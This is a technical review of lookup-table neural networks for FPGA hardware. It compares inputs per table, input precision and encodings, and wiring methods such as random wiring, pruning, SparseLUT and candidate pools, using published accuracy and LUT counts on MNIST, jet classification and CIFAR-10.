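Fewer inputs per table are better when gates are the limiting resource, and more inputs, up to six, are better when LUTs are. For the same accuracy, two-input tables need less than a fifth of the gates that six-input tables do, but about 1.8 times as many LUTs. With roughly 15,000 LUTs, accuracy is 89.6% with two inputs per table, 91.1% with four and 93.8% with six. With roughly 245,000 gates, four-input tables reach 97.1% and six-input tables 93.8%. Two-input tables using 45,000 gates are also more accurate than four-input tables using 61,000. The comparison stops at six inputs, just before the number of LUTs per table starts to grow exponentially.

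These figures leave out the counting stage, so they understate the hardware that wide layers need. Bührer and colleagues treat the size of this stage as constant in their formula for wider networks, but in their measurements it roughly doubles, from 5,170 LUTs at a width of 4,000 to 10,883 LUTs at 8,000, where it also takes 59,080 gates. If it keeps growing at this rate, the two-input network in the last table would need about 282,000 gates in total, the four-input network 240,000 and the six-input network 308,000. The large advantage of two-input tables would almost disappear, and four inputs would give the highest accuracy for the fewest gates. In LUTs, the six-input network's advantage over the two-input network would grow from 1.8-fold to 2.7-fold. These totals are rough, since synthesis can reduce the hardware by sharing logic between the stages.

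Mommen and colleagues provide a second test, with fixed random wiring and one bit per pixel. Their six-input networks had 2,000 tables per layer and their two-input networks had 8,000. At each depth from one to three layers, the six-input networks were more accurate with fewer connections per layer (12,000 compared with 16,000), but they stored four times as many table entries. The best two-input network reached 98.09% accuracy with 48,000 tables, and the best six-input network reached 98.15% with 6,000. For nearly the same accuracy, the two-input network used 2.7 times as many connections but half as many table entries.

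Part of the advantage of larger tables may simply be that they reach more pixels. Sorted by the F^L limit, the networks are also in order of accuracy, apart from one tie:

| Inputs per table | Layers | Most pixels behind one counted output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 91.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 94.6% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 96.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 36 | 97.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 216 | 98.2% |

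Six networks of different sizes cannot show that reach, the number of input bits that can affect an output, is the cause. The BitLogic comparison cannot settle the question either. It keeps the depth at two layers, so going from two inputs per neuron to six raises the maximum reach from 4 input bits to 36 while also enlarging the tables.

The two studies also report very different accuracies for two-input tables. With two layers of 8,000 tables, Mommen and colleagues reached 94.6%, while Bührer and colleagues reached only 84.7%, even though their network could learn some of its wiring. Mommen and colleagues trained for twice as many passes and encoded the pixels differently, but neither study tested what caused the gap. Bührer and colleagues found similar shortfalls when they retrained other published methods, and they attribute them to the calibration, pruning and thresholding steps that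 their shared recipe leaves out. The roughly ten-point gap is larger than the nine points that Bührer and colleagues gained by going from two inputs to six, so the size of that gain may depend on their recipe. In both studies, though, six-input tables did better than two-input ones at equal depth.

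## Dividing the input bits between more inputs and finer inputs

In the comparisons of two, four and six inputs, every table input carried one bit. Designers can also use address bits to make each input finer. A neuron with a 12-bit address can read twelve one-bit signals, six two-bit signals, four three-bit signals or three four-bit signals. Its table has 4,096 entries in every case.

| Inputs × bits | Levels per input | LUTs per neuron | Most network inputs behind one output after three layers |
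|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 2 | 85 | 1,728 |
| 6 × 2 | 4 | 170 | 216 |
| 4 × 3 | 8 | 255 | 64 |
| 3 × 4 | 16 | 340 | 27 |

The LUT counts follow from the formula of Umuroglu and colleagues, assuming that a neuron's output has as many bits as each of its inputs, since it becomes an input of the next layer. A neuron with three four-bit inputs therefore needs four times as many LUTs as one with twelve one-bit inputs, although both have twelve-bit addresses, because each of its table entries holds four bits instead of one.

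Suppose a table has only four address bits, and the available measurements a, b, c and d each lie between 0 and 1. With evenly spaced thresholds, a one-bit input records whether a value exceeds 0.5, a two-bit input records which quarter of the range it falls in, and a four-bit input records which sixteenth.

| Can the table answer this question? | a, b, c, d at 1 bit | a, b at 2 bits | a at 4 bits |
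|---|---|---|---|
| Do all four values exceed 0.5? | Yes | No | No |
| Are a and b in the same quarter? | No | Yes | No |
| Is a between 0.25 and 0.75? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is a between 0.5 and 0.5625? | No | No | Yes |

Each version sorts every possible measurement into one of 16 groups and must give the same output for everything in a group. Moving the threshold of a one-bit input changes the groups, but no single threshold can test whether *a* lies between two limits.

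In the finished circuit, the choice between more inputs and finer inputs is a choice of wiring. A table with four output bits is equivalent to four one-bit tables that read the same 12 wires, and both versions take 340 LUTs. Given the same encoded inputs, a network of one-bit tables with suitable wiring and contents could therefore reproduce a network with four-bit signals without using more LUTs. It could also compute functions that the four-bit network can't, because each table can take its 12 wires from 12 different neurons. If multi-bit signals give better accuracy for the same hardware, the cause must be the training, the choice of wires or the precision of the network's own inputs.

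### The LogicNets experiments

Umuroglu and colleagues trained jet classifiers of many shapes with one-, two- and three-bit signals. Their smallest two-bit network, at 2,120 modelled LUTs, scored 88.7%, while the best binary network scored 85.3% with 7,392. Three-bit networks did better than two-bit ones, but the gain was smaller than that from one bit to two. Adding neurons improved the binary networks slightly and the others hardly at all.

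These scores are much higher than the 67.8% to 71.8% of the main jet networks in the same paper, which calls both sets of scores accuracy and doesn't explain the difference. Akhauri's thesis suggests that the higher scores are instead AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It lists a two-bit network, also with 2,120 LUTs, whose average AUC is 88.70%, so the paper's 88.7% is almost certainly an AUC. AUC is the probability that a random jet of a given class gets a higher score for that class than a random jet of another class. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, but an accuracy of only 20% when there are five equally common classes.

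The comparison is less clear-cut because another two-bit network in the thesis has an AUC of 85.32%, no better than the best binary network. It differs from the 88.70% network in having three inputs per neuron instead of four, narrower hidden layers and a dense last layer. Together, those changes affect AUC as much as the second bit seems to. The hardware saving is better supported than the gain in AUC, since the weaker two-bit network still needs only 1,671 modelled LUTs, less than a quarter of the binary network's total. However, the saving is an estimate, because all these counts come from the formula and synthesis shrinks some networks far more than others.

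Part of the gain may come from the network's inputs. Umuroglu and colleagues normally use one bit-width for all layers, so a binary network probably received each of the 16 jet measurements as a single bit. It could then distinguish at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 jets, however many neurons it had. One 16-input table for each output bit, at 1,365 modelled LUTs per table, could replace the entire network. Two bits per measurement raise the limit to 2³², or about 4.3 billion jets.

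On MNIST, Akhauri found that going from one bit per input to two helped, but not if it meant using fewer inputs. At a fixed address width it always does, since a second bit would reduce twelve inputs to six. Differences between the tasks could explain the results. A jet has only 16 measurements, so a few inputs already cover much of the available information, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and much of what matters about each one is whether it is blank. A poor balance between the number of inputs and their precision can also waste a lot of hardware. Some of Akhauri's jet networks had a million modelled LUTs but barely outperformed others with 2,500, which he attributed to oversized last layers and overly wide tables.

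More address bits did not always give better results in the intrusion-detection networks. A network with seven two-bit inputs per neuron (14 bits) reached 91.30%, while one with five three-bit inputs (15 bits) reached only 88.68% and took more LUTs after synthesis.

The two networks also have different hidden layers, with 593, 256, 128 and 128 neurons in the two-bit network and 593, 100, 100 and 100 in the three-bit network. Layer sizes can change the score by more than the gap between these two networks. A smaller network with the same seven two-bit inputs and two hidden layers, of 593 and 100 neurons, scored 83.88%.

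Having fewer inputs per neuron also leaves more neurons without a path to the output. Random wiring should connect about 360 of the three-bit network's 894 neurons (40%) to the output, compared with about two-thirds of the neurons in the two-bit network. With seven inputs per neuron, about 540 of the three-bit network's neurons would be connected. The three-bit network's lower score could therefore come from its narrower layers, its fewer inputs per neuron, or both.

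### Binary and thermometer codes

A binary code with b bits distinguishes 2^b levels, while a thermometer code of the same length distinguishes only b + 1, because a value that exceeds a high threshold also exceeds all the lower ones. Telling 16 levels apart takes four bits in binary and 15 in a thermometer code.

A table that reads several thermometer bits of the same value has entries that no input can ever address. With a 12-bit address, the waste grows quickly as the inputs get finer:

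| Inputs × bits | Possible addresses, binary code | Possible addresses, thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 6 × 2 | 4,096 | 729 |
| 4 × 3 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 3 × 4 | 4,096 | 125 |

*ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) converts trained convolutional networks into four-input tables. If a table reads two thermometer bits of the same value, those bits can take only three of their four combinations, so the table uses at most 12 of its 16 entries. Fojcik and colleagues therefore connect each table that reads the encoded values to four different positions in the image window, which uses all four bits for more inputs and none for finer ones.

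The advantage of a thermometer code is that each bit can be interpreted by itself. A rule containing the bit "a exceeds 0.5" is easy to read. The leading bit of a binary code carries the same information, but the last bit of a two-bit code is on in the second and fourth quarters of the range. In an eight-bit code, the last bit flips 255 times as the value rises across the range. LogicNets can use binary codes safely because each neuron receives all the bits of every signal it reads, whereas a neuron in a network that wires up bits individually may receive only some of them.

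Bührer and colleagues compared the codes on MNIST, using four-input tables and the same training recipe for each. The signals between layers are always one bit, so only the encoding of the pixels changes. The quantile thermometer sets its thresholds from the distribution of pixel values. The last column gives the size of the encoder alone.

| Encoder | Bits per pixel | Accuracy, 8,000 tables per layer | 16,000 | 32,000 | Encoder LUTs |
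|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile thermometer | 4 | 91.26% | 94.84% | 97.15% | 1,568 |
| Quantile thermometer | 8 | 91.15% | 94.84% | 97.09% | 3,136 |
| Evenly spaced thermometer | 4 | 90.39% | 94.19% | 96.89% | 5,488 |
| Evenly spaced thermometer | 8 | 90.42% | 94.27% | 96.81% | 10,976 |
| Binary | 2 | 89.78% | 93.51% | 96.38% | 3,920 |
| Binary | 8 | 88.59% | 92.61% | 95.55% | 12,544 |

The eight-bit binary code is the most precise of the six, yet it has the lowest accuracy at every width. A likely reason is that only one in eight of its wires carries a leading bit, and each table input has only eight candidate wires. In the two-bit code, half of the wires carry a leading bit, and its accuracy comes within 0.7 percentage points of the evenly spaced four-bit thermometer's with half as many wires.

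Going from four evenly spaced thresholds to eight changes accuracy by less than 0.1 points but doubles the encoder's size. The encoder takes 10,976 LUTs, nearly three-quarters as much hardware as two layers of 8,000 tables.

The quantile thermometer has the highest accuracy and the smallest encoder, but Bührer and colleagues warn that most of its accuracy advantage, and nearly all of the hardware saving at four bits, are specific to MNIST. At four bits, all its thresholds are zero, so synthesis merges the four comparisons into one. With eight thresholds, seven are zero and the last is about 0.71, which leaves three distinguishable levels. The sweep therefore compares an almost binary encoding with truly multilevel codes, and provides little evidence of how well quantile thresholds work when pixel values are spread out.

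Designers use finer codes for colour photographs. According to Bührer and colleagues' overview of earlier methods, Petersen and colleagues used one threshold per pixel on MNIST, but three or 31 per colour channel on CIFAR-10. Bacellar and colleagues used three thresholds on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. The encoder sweep doesn't include CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether the extra thresholds are worthwhile there.

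### Finer inputs in the first layer

Some networks give first-layer neurons fewer but finer inputs than later neurons. *ReducedLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-layer jet classifier in which each first-layer neuron reads two seven-bit inputs and each later neuron reads three four-bit inputs. Each first-layer table has 16,384 entries, and each later table has 4,096. With a third seven-bit input, each first-layer table would need about 2.1 million entries.

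Precision matters most at the network's inputs because later layers can't recover a distinction that the encoder has dropped. If a one-bit input turns both 0.6 and 0.9 into 1, no later table can separate them. Signals between layers can be coarser because training determines what they represent. For example, a neuron can combine two seven-bit measurements into a four-bit output that keeps mainly the distinctions useful to later layers.

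Reading only two inputs per neuron also limits a jet classifier less than it would an image classifier. The first layer of this classifier has 128 neurons, so each of the 16 measurements goes to 16 neurons on average, and later layers can combine the results. Cassidy and colleagues' MNIST network uses six two-bit inputs per neuron in every layer, including the first.

The finer first layer was not tested separately. The five-layer jet network scores 74.9%, and a two-layer network with three four-bit inputs throughout scores 72.5%, but the five-layer network also has 453 neurons instead of 37.

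Fojcik and colleagues also give the first layer more precision, with 63 thresholds per value compared with 15 in the middle layers. They chose these numbers by hand. In a separate test on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, they found that rounding the values passed between layers to three bits was enough to keep the original accuracy after five further passes through the training data. This supports the idea that a network can adapt to coarse internal signals, though the test was a single run.

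### Learning the number of bits

In most of these networks, the designer fixes the number of bits and training adjusts only the spacing of the levels. LogicNets does this with a learned scale factor. *KANELÉ* (2025), which puts learned one-variable functions on the connections, gives each layer its own bit-width and learned scale. Its input encoder also includes a shift for measurements whose values are not spread evenly around zero.

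Sun, Que and colleagues (2026), in *HGQ-LUT*, make the bit-widths themselves trainable, separately for every connection. They criticise an earlier mixed-precision design, NeuraLUT-Assemble, because its users must set the bit-widths by hand for each block of the network. In their own design, each table reads a single signal of several bits, and an adder combines the table outputs. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for the estimated number of LUTs. On a chip with six-input LUTs, the estimate for all but the smallest tables is

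LUTs = n × 2^(m−6),

where m is the number of input bits and n the number of output bits. A table with eight input bits and four output bits counts as 16 LUTs. Removing two input bits reduces this to 4, while removing two output bits reduces it only to 8. Training therefore has a strong incentive to drop input bits that contribute little to accuracy. If the input or output bit-width of a table reaches zero, the connection disappears. The same process thus settles both which signals a neuron reads and how finely it reads each one.

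A quantiser can clamp values outside its range to the nearest limit or let them wrap around to the other end of the range. Clamping a table's inputs would require comparators on the chip, so Sun and colleagues let them wrap. They clamp the outputs, which needs no extra hardware because the software applies the limit when it writes the table.

Gradually changing the weight of the penalty produces a range of networks from a single training run. On jet classification, these networks reach 76.9% accuracy with 5,667 LUTs, 76.0% with 1,293 and 74.2% with 226. Going from 1,293 LUTs to 226 removes more than four-fifths of them and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. It is unclear how much of this efficiency comes from the learned bit-widths, because adding the outputs of many small tables also avoids the exponential growth in table size that comes from reading several fine inputs in one table.

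## Choosing which inputs each neuron keeps

A neuron that reads six of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has about 316 trillion possible sets of inputs. In later layers, the candidates are the previous layer's outputs, which change during training. Designers either pick the inputs at random before training or use training to find better ones. The neuron's table is the same size either way, so better wiring can raise accuracy without adding entries.

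### Fixed random wiring

LogicNets and most of its successors use fixed random wiring, which keeps the compute needed for training low because each neuron has only F weights instead of one for each of the N outputs of the previous layer.

The theoretical motivation comes from expander graphs, which have few connections but in which every small group of nodes has many different neighbours. In a layer of neurons with this property, any small group reads almost as many different signals as it has connections. Large randomly wired layers very probably have this property. For example, ten neurons with six random pixels each have 60 connections and read about 58 different pixels on average. With such wiring, any part of the input can influence many outputs within a few layers.

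This argument assumes that all signals are equally useful, but on MNIST they are not. In *SparseLUT*, Lou, Wu and Leong (2025) trained networks with 256 first-layer neurons and averaged the size of the weights on each pixel. In the dense network, the largest weights were near the centre of the image, where the digits are. Random wiring with six inputs per neuron spread the weights evenly over the image, including its mostly blank border. The 1,536 connections in such a layer should reach about 674 pixels and leave about 110 unconnected. Chance determines whether those unconnected pixels lie in the border or in the middle of a digit.

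### Pruning a trained network

To prune a network, the designer trains a dense version, keeps each neuron's F largest weights by absolute value, and trains again. Lou and colleagues cite a comparison by Gale and colleagues in which this simple criterion worked about as well as more complex ones. Pruning was added to PolyLUT in 2025. PolyLUT is a variant of LogicNets that tabulates a polynomial of the inputs instead of a weighted sum. Bührer and colleagues write that its dense training includes a penalty that pushes groups of weights towards zero, and that the remaining weights restart from new random values after pruning.

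Ranking can select poor inputs because it scores each one by its role in the dense network. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are almost always equal, and a dense neuron gives each a weight of 0.5. A third pixel carries different information and has a weight of 0.4. If the neuron can keep only two inputs, ranking keeps the two neighbours and drops the third pixel, even though the third pixel and either neighbour would together carry more information.

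Even so, pruned wiring can be much more accurate than random wiring. *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization*, a 2026 extension of the SparseLUT paper, compares the two in NeuraLUT-Assemble, which builds wide neurons from several small tables. Replacing random wiring with pruned wiring raised accuracy from 95.52% to 97.90% on MNIST, but only from 74.85% to 75.00% on jet classification.

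### Dropping and regrowing connections

Pruning never brings a dropped input back. SparseLUT, the method of Lou and colleagues, can restore inputs during training. It adapts an earlier algorithm called Deep Rewiring so that every neuron ends with exactly F inputs:

1. Every possible connection has an adjustable strength θ and a random sign that never changes. While θ is above zero, the connection is active, and its weight is θ with that sign.
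2. Each training step updates the active connections by θ ← θ − η × (∂E/∂θ + α − v). Here η is the learning rate, E the prediction error, α a penalty on large strengths and v random noise.
3. Any connection whose θ falls below zero becomes inactive.
4. If a neuron has fewer than F active connections, the algorithm activates some of its inactive ones at random, with a strength of 10⁻¹².
5. If a neuron has more than F, the algorithm subtracts a small amount, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, from its weakest surplus connections. In the last 60 of the 300 passes through the data, it disconnects them immediately.

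In the experiments, every neuron starts with all N inputs. At the larger penalty, a connection of strength 0.05 would take about 500 subtractions to disappear if nothing else changed it. The algorithm re-ranks the connections at every step, so a connection that becomes more useful in the meantime can leave the weakest group.

A restored connection starts so close to zero that one unfavourable step disconnects it again. Noise aside, it stays connected only if making its weight larger, with the sign fixed, reduces the error. In the example of the two neighbouring pixels, the third pixel could return if training pushed one of the neighbours below zero.

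This search uses unrounded weights. Lou and colleagues keep only the wiring it finds, use it to replace the random wiring in the quantised network, and train that network from scratch. For PolyLUT on MNIST, the search took 2.6 hours and the training took 3.9 hours. The finished circuits used about as many LUTs as the randomly wired ones and ran at similar speeds.

The next table compares the two kinds of wiring for LogicNets, PolyLUT with polynomials of degree two, and NeuraLUT, which tabulates a small neural network inside each neuron. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have six two-bit inputs per neuron. The smaller jet networks have four three-bit inputs, or three four-bit inputs for NeuraLUT. The larger jet networks have three inputs of four or five bits in most layers. The CIFAR-10 results come from the extended paper.

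| Task | Method | Random wiring | SparseLUT wiring | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LogicNets | 93.76% | 95.89% | 2.13 |
| MNIST | PolyLUT | 95.42% | 97.13% | 1.71 |
| MNIST | NeuraLUT | 95.20% | 96.96% | 1.76 |
| Jets, smaller | LogicNets | 71.65% | 72.10% | 0.45 |
| Jets, smaller | PolyLUT | 71.98% | 72.15% | 0.17 |
| Jets, smaller | NeuraLUT | 72.01% | 72.95% | 0.94 |
| Jets, larger | LogicNets | 74.48% | 74.65% | 0.17 |
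| Jets, larger | PolyLUT | 74.94% | 75.01% | 0.07 |
| Jets, larger | NeuraLUT | 74.93% | 74.98% | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | LogicNets | 38.83% | 40.99% | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | PolyLUT | 42.66% | 46.10% | 3.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | NeuraLUT | 42.98% | 46.38% | 3.40 |

The gains on images are much larger than those on jets. Lou and colleagues attribute this to sparse wiring having less effect on jets to begin with, where it reduces accuracy by less than a point in most of the networks. With only 16 measurements to choose from, a random draw is also less likely to miss the important ones. NeuraLUT's 0.94-point gain on jets is an exception, which they attribute to its finer four-bit signals. The network also has just 32 hidden neurons with three inputs each, so a few poor draws may reduce its accuracy more than they would in a larger network. They did not test either explanation.

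The MNIST gains are well supported. Lou and colleagues trained each method with five different random wirings, and SparseLUT beat all of them by 1.4 to 2.1 points. They don't report the spread across wirings for jets, where gains of 0.05 or 0.07 points could be due to chance.

Choosing a neuron's inputs well can make extra inputs unnecessary. *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference* also reports the accuracy of randomly wired networks with more inputs per neuron.

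| Network | Random wiring | SparseLUT, same number of inputs | Random wiring, more inputs | Table growth from the extra inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNets, MNIST | 93.8% (6 inputs) | 95.9% | 96.1% (10 inputs) | 256× |
| PolyLUT, MNIST | 95.4% (6 inputs) | 97.1% | 97.3% (10 inputs) | 256× |
| LogicNets, smaller jets | 71.6% (4 inputs) | 72.1% | 72.1% (7 inputs) | 512× |
| LogicNets, larger jets | 74.5% (3 inputs) | 74.7% | 74.9% (5 inputs) | 1,024× |

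On MNIST, six well-chosen inputs per neuron work almost as well as ten random ones. Much of the apparent benefit of more inputs may therefore come from a better chance of including the right ones.

The need for the regrowth step is less clear. Applied to NeuraLUT-Assemble, SparseLUT reached 98.10% accuracy on MNIST and 75.03% on jets, only 0.20 and 0.03 points above ordinary pruning. Pruning alone gave more than nine-tenths of SparseLUT's MNIST gain over random wiring. The pruned 2025 version of PolyLUT reached 97.5% on MNIST, higher than PolyLUT with SparseLUT wiring, but it used 75,131 LUTs instead of 59,790, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wiring.

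Lou and colleagues also tested a version of Deep Rewiring adapted to a fixed number of inputs. It beat the average random wiring, but for LogicNets its result fell within the range of the five random wirings. They credit SparseLUT's advantage to its long early phase, in which neurons may have more than F inputs and the number of connections dropped need not equal the number added.

### Removing inputs from existing tables

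When training adjusts the table entries directly, weight size doesn't show how important an input is, because all inputs share the same entries. In *Logic Shrinkage*, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2021) instead measure how much the output changes when an input flips. They compare the table entries for the input's two values under each combination of the other inputs, then sum the absolute differences, so an input that never changes the output scores zero.

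To remove an input, they replace each pair of entries that differ only in that input with the pair's average. Their example is a two-input table whose entries are still real numbers, with a positive entry standing for 1 and a negative one for 0:

| x₁ | x₂ | Entry | Entry after removing x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

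The score is 0.89 + 0.90 = 1.79 for x₁ and 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 for x₂. Before x₂ is removed, rounding would turn this table into x₁ AND x₂. Afterwards, the table passes on x₁, which needs no logic. The unrounded entries matter because both inputs of a rounded AND would score the same. The score weights every combination of inputs equally, however often each occurs in the data.

Logic shrinkage, by Wang and colleagues, starts from their earlier design, LUTNet. LUTNet takes a binarised network, deletes most of its connections and replaces each remaining one-bit multiplication with a table of K inputs, most of them chosen at random. An adder still combines the table outputs. Logic shrinkage ranks the inputs of all the tables together and removes the lowest-scoring ones in three rounds, with 20 passes of retraining after each. Some tables keep all K inputs, while others lose every input and disappear.

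These are results for one CIFAR-10 network that began with four-input tables:

| Inputs removed | Accuracy | Tables left after synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.11% | 53,430 |
| 25% | 84.51% | 40,209 |
| 50% | 84.82% | 21,451 |
| 75% | 84.74% | 3,212 |
| 87.5% | 84.00% | 945 |

Removing three-quarters of the inputs cut the number of tables left after synthesis by 94%, and accuracy rose slightly. Most of the tables then had a single input, so synthesis could replace them with wires or absorb them into neighbouring logic. The method had in effect kept about a quarter of a largely random set of inputs. The whole circuit shrank much less than the number of tables did, because the adders and the other layers remained. The circuit was 1.54 times smaller than the best LUTNet design of similar accuracy and used 1.31 times less energy.

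Two controls show that the choice of inputs matters. At equal accuracy, circuits with randomly removed inputs were 1.5 times larger than those from logic shrinkage. Removing half the inputs from a four-input design also gave higher accuracy than any design Wang and colleagues built with two-input tables from the start, with the same number of inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, logic shrinkage made the circuit 2.67 times smaller, but the researchers built only one layer of that network.

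### Candidate pools

Logic gate networks and directly trained tables can learn their wiring by gradient descent, along with their contents. Each input pin (one input position of a gate or table) has a pool of candidate signals with adjustable scores. As with the choice of gates in a logic gate network, training works with a weighted average of the candidates:

a = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_k g_k.

The g's are the candidate signals, and the p's are their softmax probabilities. Only the highest-scoring candidate remains after training, so the finished circuit is no larger than one with random wiring.

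The slope of *a* with respect to candidate i's score is pᵢ × (gᵢ − a). If four candidates have values 1, 0, 1 and 1 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the pin receives *a* = 0.7 and the slopes are 0.15, −0.21, 0.03 and 0.03. When a higher *a* would reduce the error, training raises the scores of the three candidates with value 1. The leading candidate's slope is five times that of the other two, although all three have the same value, so an early lead tends to persist.

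The pool may hold only a few random candidates or the entire previous layer. LILogicNet's main version uses 32 candidates per pin, whereas the differentiable weightless networks of Bacellar and colleagues allow any signal from the previous layer. An unrestricted pool needs far more memory during training. A layer of 4,000 four-input tables with 4,000 input signals needs 64 million scores, compared with 256,000 for pools of 16 candidates.

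Mommen and colleagues tested several pool sizes on MNIST in July 2026, using 2,000 six-input tables per layer:

| Layers | Random wiring | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.4% |

In the single-layer networks, every table reads six pixels directly, so learned wiring cannot let a table read more pixels. The 3.9-point gain must come from which pixels the tables read and how they combine them. A pool of eight candidates provides most of that gain. The best result, 98.88%, came from a two-layer network with unrestricted pools and 4,000 tables in total. In deep networks, smaller pools lost less accuracy to rounding. Six-layer networks scored 96.8% with eight candidates and 93.7% with the unrestricted pool.

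Learned wiring saved even more hardware in two-input gate networks. A single layer of 8,000 gates with unrestricted pools reached 98.45% on MNIST, while Petersen and colleagues used 384,000 randomly wired gates to reach 98.47%. Learned wiring also helped on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, where two layers of 4,000 gates with candidate pools matched six randomly wired layers of 8,000.

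### The BitLogic connectivity sweep

Bührer and colleagues found a much smaller benefit under BitLogic's shared training recipe. They trained two-layer networks of four-input tables on MNIST and changed only the wiring. The "Random, no repeats" variant avoids duplicate draws.

| Wiring | 1,000 tables per layer | 2,000 | 4,000 | LUTs at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.55% | 86.95% | 88.19% | 1,896 |
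| Random, no repeats | 84.10% | 86.62% | 87.97% | 1,917 |
| 4 candidates | 85.38% | 86.90% | 88.55% | 1,852 |
| 8 candidates | 85.02% | 87.22% | 88.51% | 1,828 |
| 16 candidates | 86.19% | 87.28% | 88.84% | 1,850 |
| All candidates | 79.10% | 81.18% | 81.47% | 1,262 |

Pools of 16 beat random wiring by 1.6 points in the narrowest network but only 0.65 in the widest. The smaller gain is weak evidence, because each setting had only two training runs and the random-wiring results in the widest network varied by about 0.4 points between them.

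The unrestricted pool did far worse than random wiring. Bührer and colleagues found that many of its pins had ended up connected to the same wires, so each layer used about 20% fewer distinct wires than with pools of 16. When two inputs of a four-input table read the same wire, only eight of its 16 entries can be used, which makes it equivalent to a three-input table. Synthesis removes the unused logic, which explains the low LUT count.

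A 20% loss of distinct wires seems small for a seven-point drop in accuracy. The count may understate the duplication, because the pixel encoder put the same bit on most of each pixel's eight wires. The network may also have come to depend on averages of many wires and lost accuracy when each pin had to keep just one. Bührer and colleagues do not report the accuracy before that step.

Their comparison of published methods also tests learned wiring, because their versions of LILogicNet and the original logic gate network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST differ only in the wiring. Learning the wiring from pools of 32 candidates raised MNIST accuracy from 75.9% to 80.4% with 4,000 gates per layer, and from 93.7% to 95.7% with 64,000. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose by 1.1 points in the narrower network and fell by 0.8 points in the wider one. This differs from the Fashion-MNIST result of Mommen and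 colleagues, so the value of learned wiring depends on the training recipe as well as the task.

### Why unrestricted pools failed in one study and worked in another

The two studies seem to disagree about unrestricted pools, which gave the worst result in BitLogic and the best in the experiments of Mommen and colleagues. Their two-layer table networks differ in several ways:

| | BitLogic | Mommen and colleagues |
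|---|---|---|
| Tables per layer | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Inputs per table | 4 | 6 |
| Passes through the data | 100 | 200 |
| Starting scores | All zero | Random |
| Signal on a pin during training | Average of all candidates | Highest-scoring candidate |
| Accuracy, random wiring | 88.19% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy, unrestricted pool | 81.47% | 98.88% |

More than half of the 17-point gap between the unrestricted networks also appears with random wiring, so that part has other causes. Opening the pool of candidate inputs lost 6.7 points in one study and gained 1.2 in the other, and this difference needs explaining.

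A likely explanation is that every pin receives the same average if all scores start at zero and the pool contains the whole layer. In the first layer, that average is the share of input bits that are on, which is roughly the amount of ink in the image. Since the pins start out identical, they can easily drift towards the same few informative wires. Small random pools prevent this because each pin averages a different set of signals.

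Mommen and colleagues give each pin random initial scores to avoid the common starting point. Their straight-through estimator passes only the highest-scoring candidate to each pin, so each pin uses a single connection during training, as it will in the finished circuit.

Their gate networks, when trained with averaged signals and BitLogic's learning rate of 0.01, failed much as BitLogic's did. Accuracy was 98% with one layer, 82% with two and 45% with three. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 was enough to fix two-layer networks, which reached 98.92% with 8,000 gates per layer. Deeper networks also needed the straight-through estimator. The straight-through estimator also helped networks of six-input tables, but the higher learning rate did not.

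The results are therefore compatible, since unrestricted pools can fail under BitLogic's simple training recipe and still work under the one Mommen and colleagues used. Neither study establishes which change in the recipe is decisive for tables, because nobody has rerun the BitLogic sweep with random starting scores or single-candidate signals.

BitLogic's data also suggest that unrestricted pools do not always collapse. In the comparison of published methods, Bührer and colleagues retrained a differentiable weightless network with an unrestricted pool and 4,000 tables per layer, which reached 87.11%. This network had six inputs per table instead of four, a different method for training the entries and a coarser pixel encoding. They do not examine which of these differences prevented the larger loss.

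## What a table can compute and what training puts in it

Wiring and precision determine which bits a table receives, but not what it does with them. A table with n one-bit inputs can compute any of 2^(2^n) functions. An ordinary neuron, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches a threshold, can compute only some of these, called threshold functions. The counts of threshold functions below come from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

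| Inputs | Entries | All functions | Threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 0.002% |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 15,028,134 | about 1 in 1.2 trillion |

The standard example of a function outside this set is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b could compute it. With both inputs off the output is 0, so b must be negative. Either input alone gives a 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be at least 0. Adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0. The neuron would then output 1 with both inputs on, but XOR outputs 0. A similar argument rules out the opposite function, XNOR. A weighted sum can produce the other 14 two-input functions.

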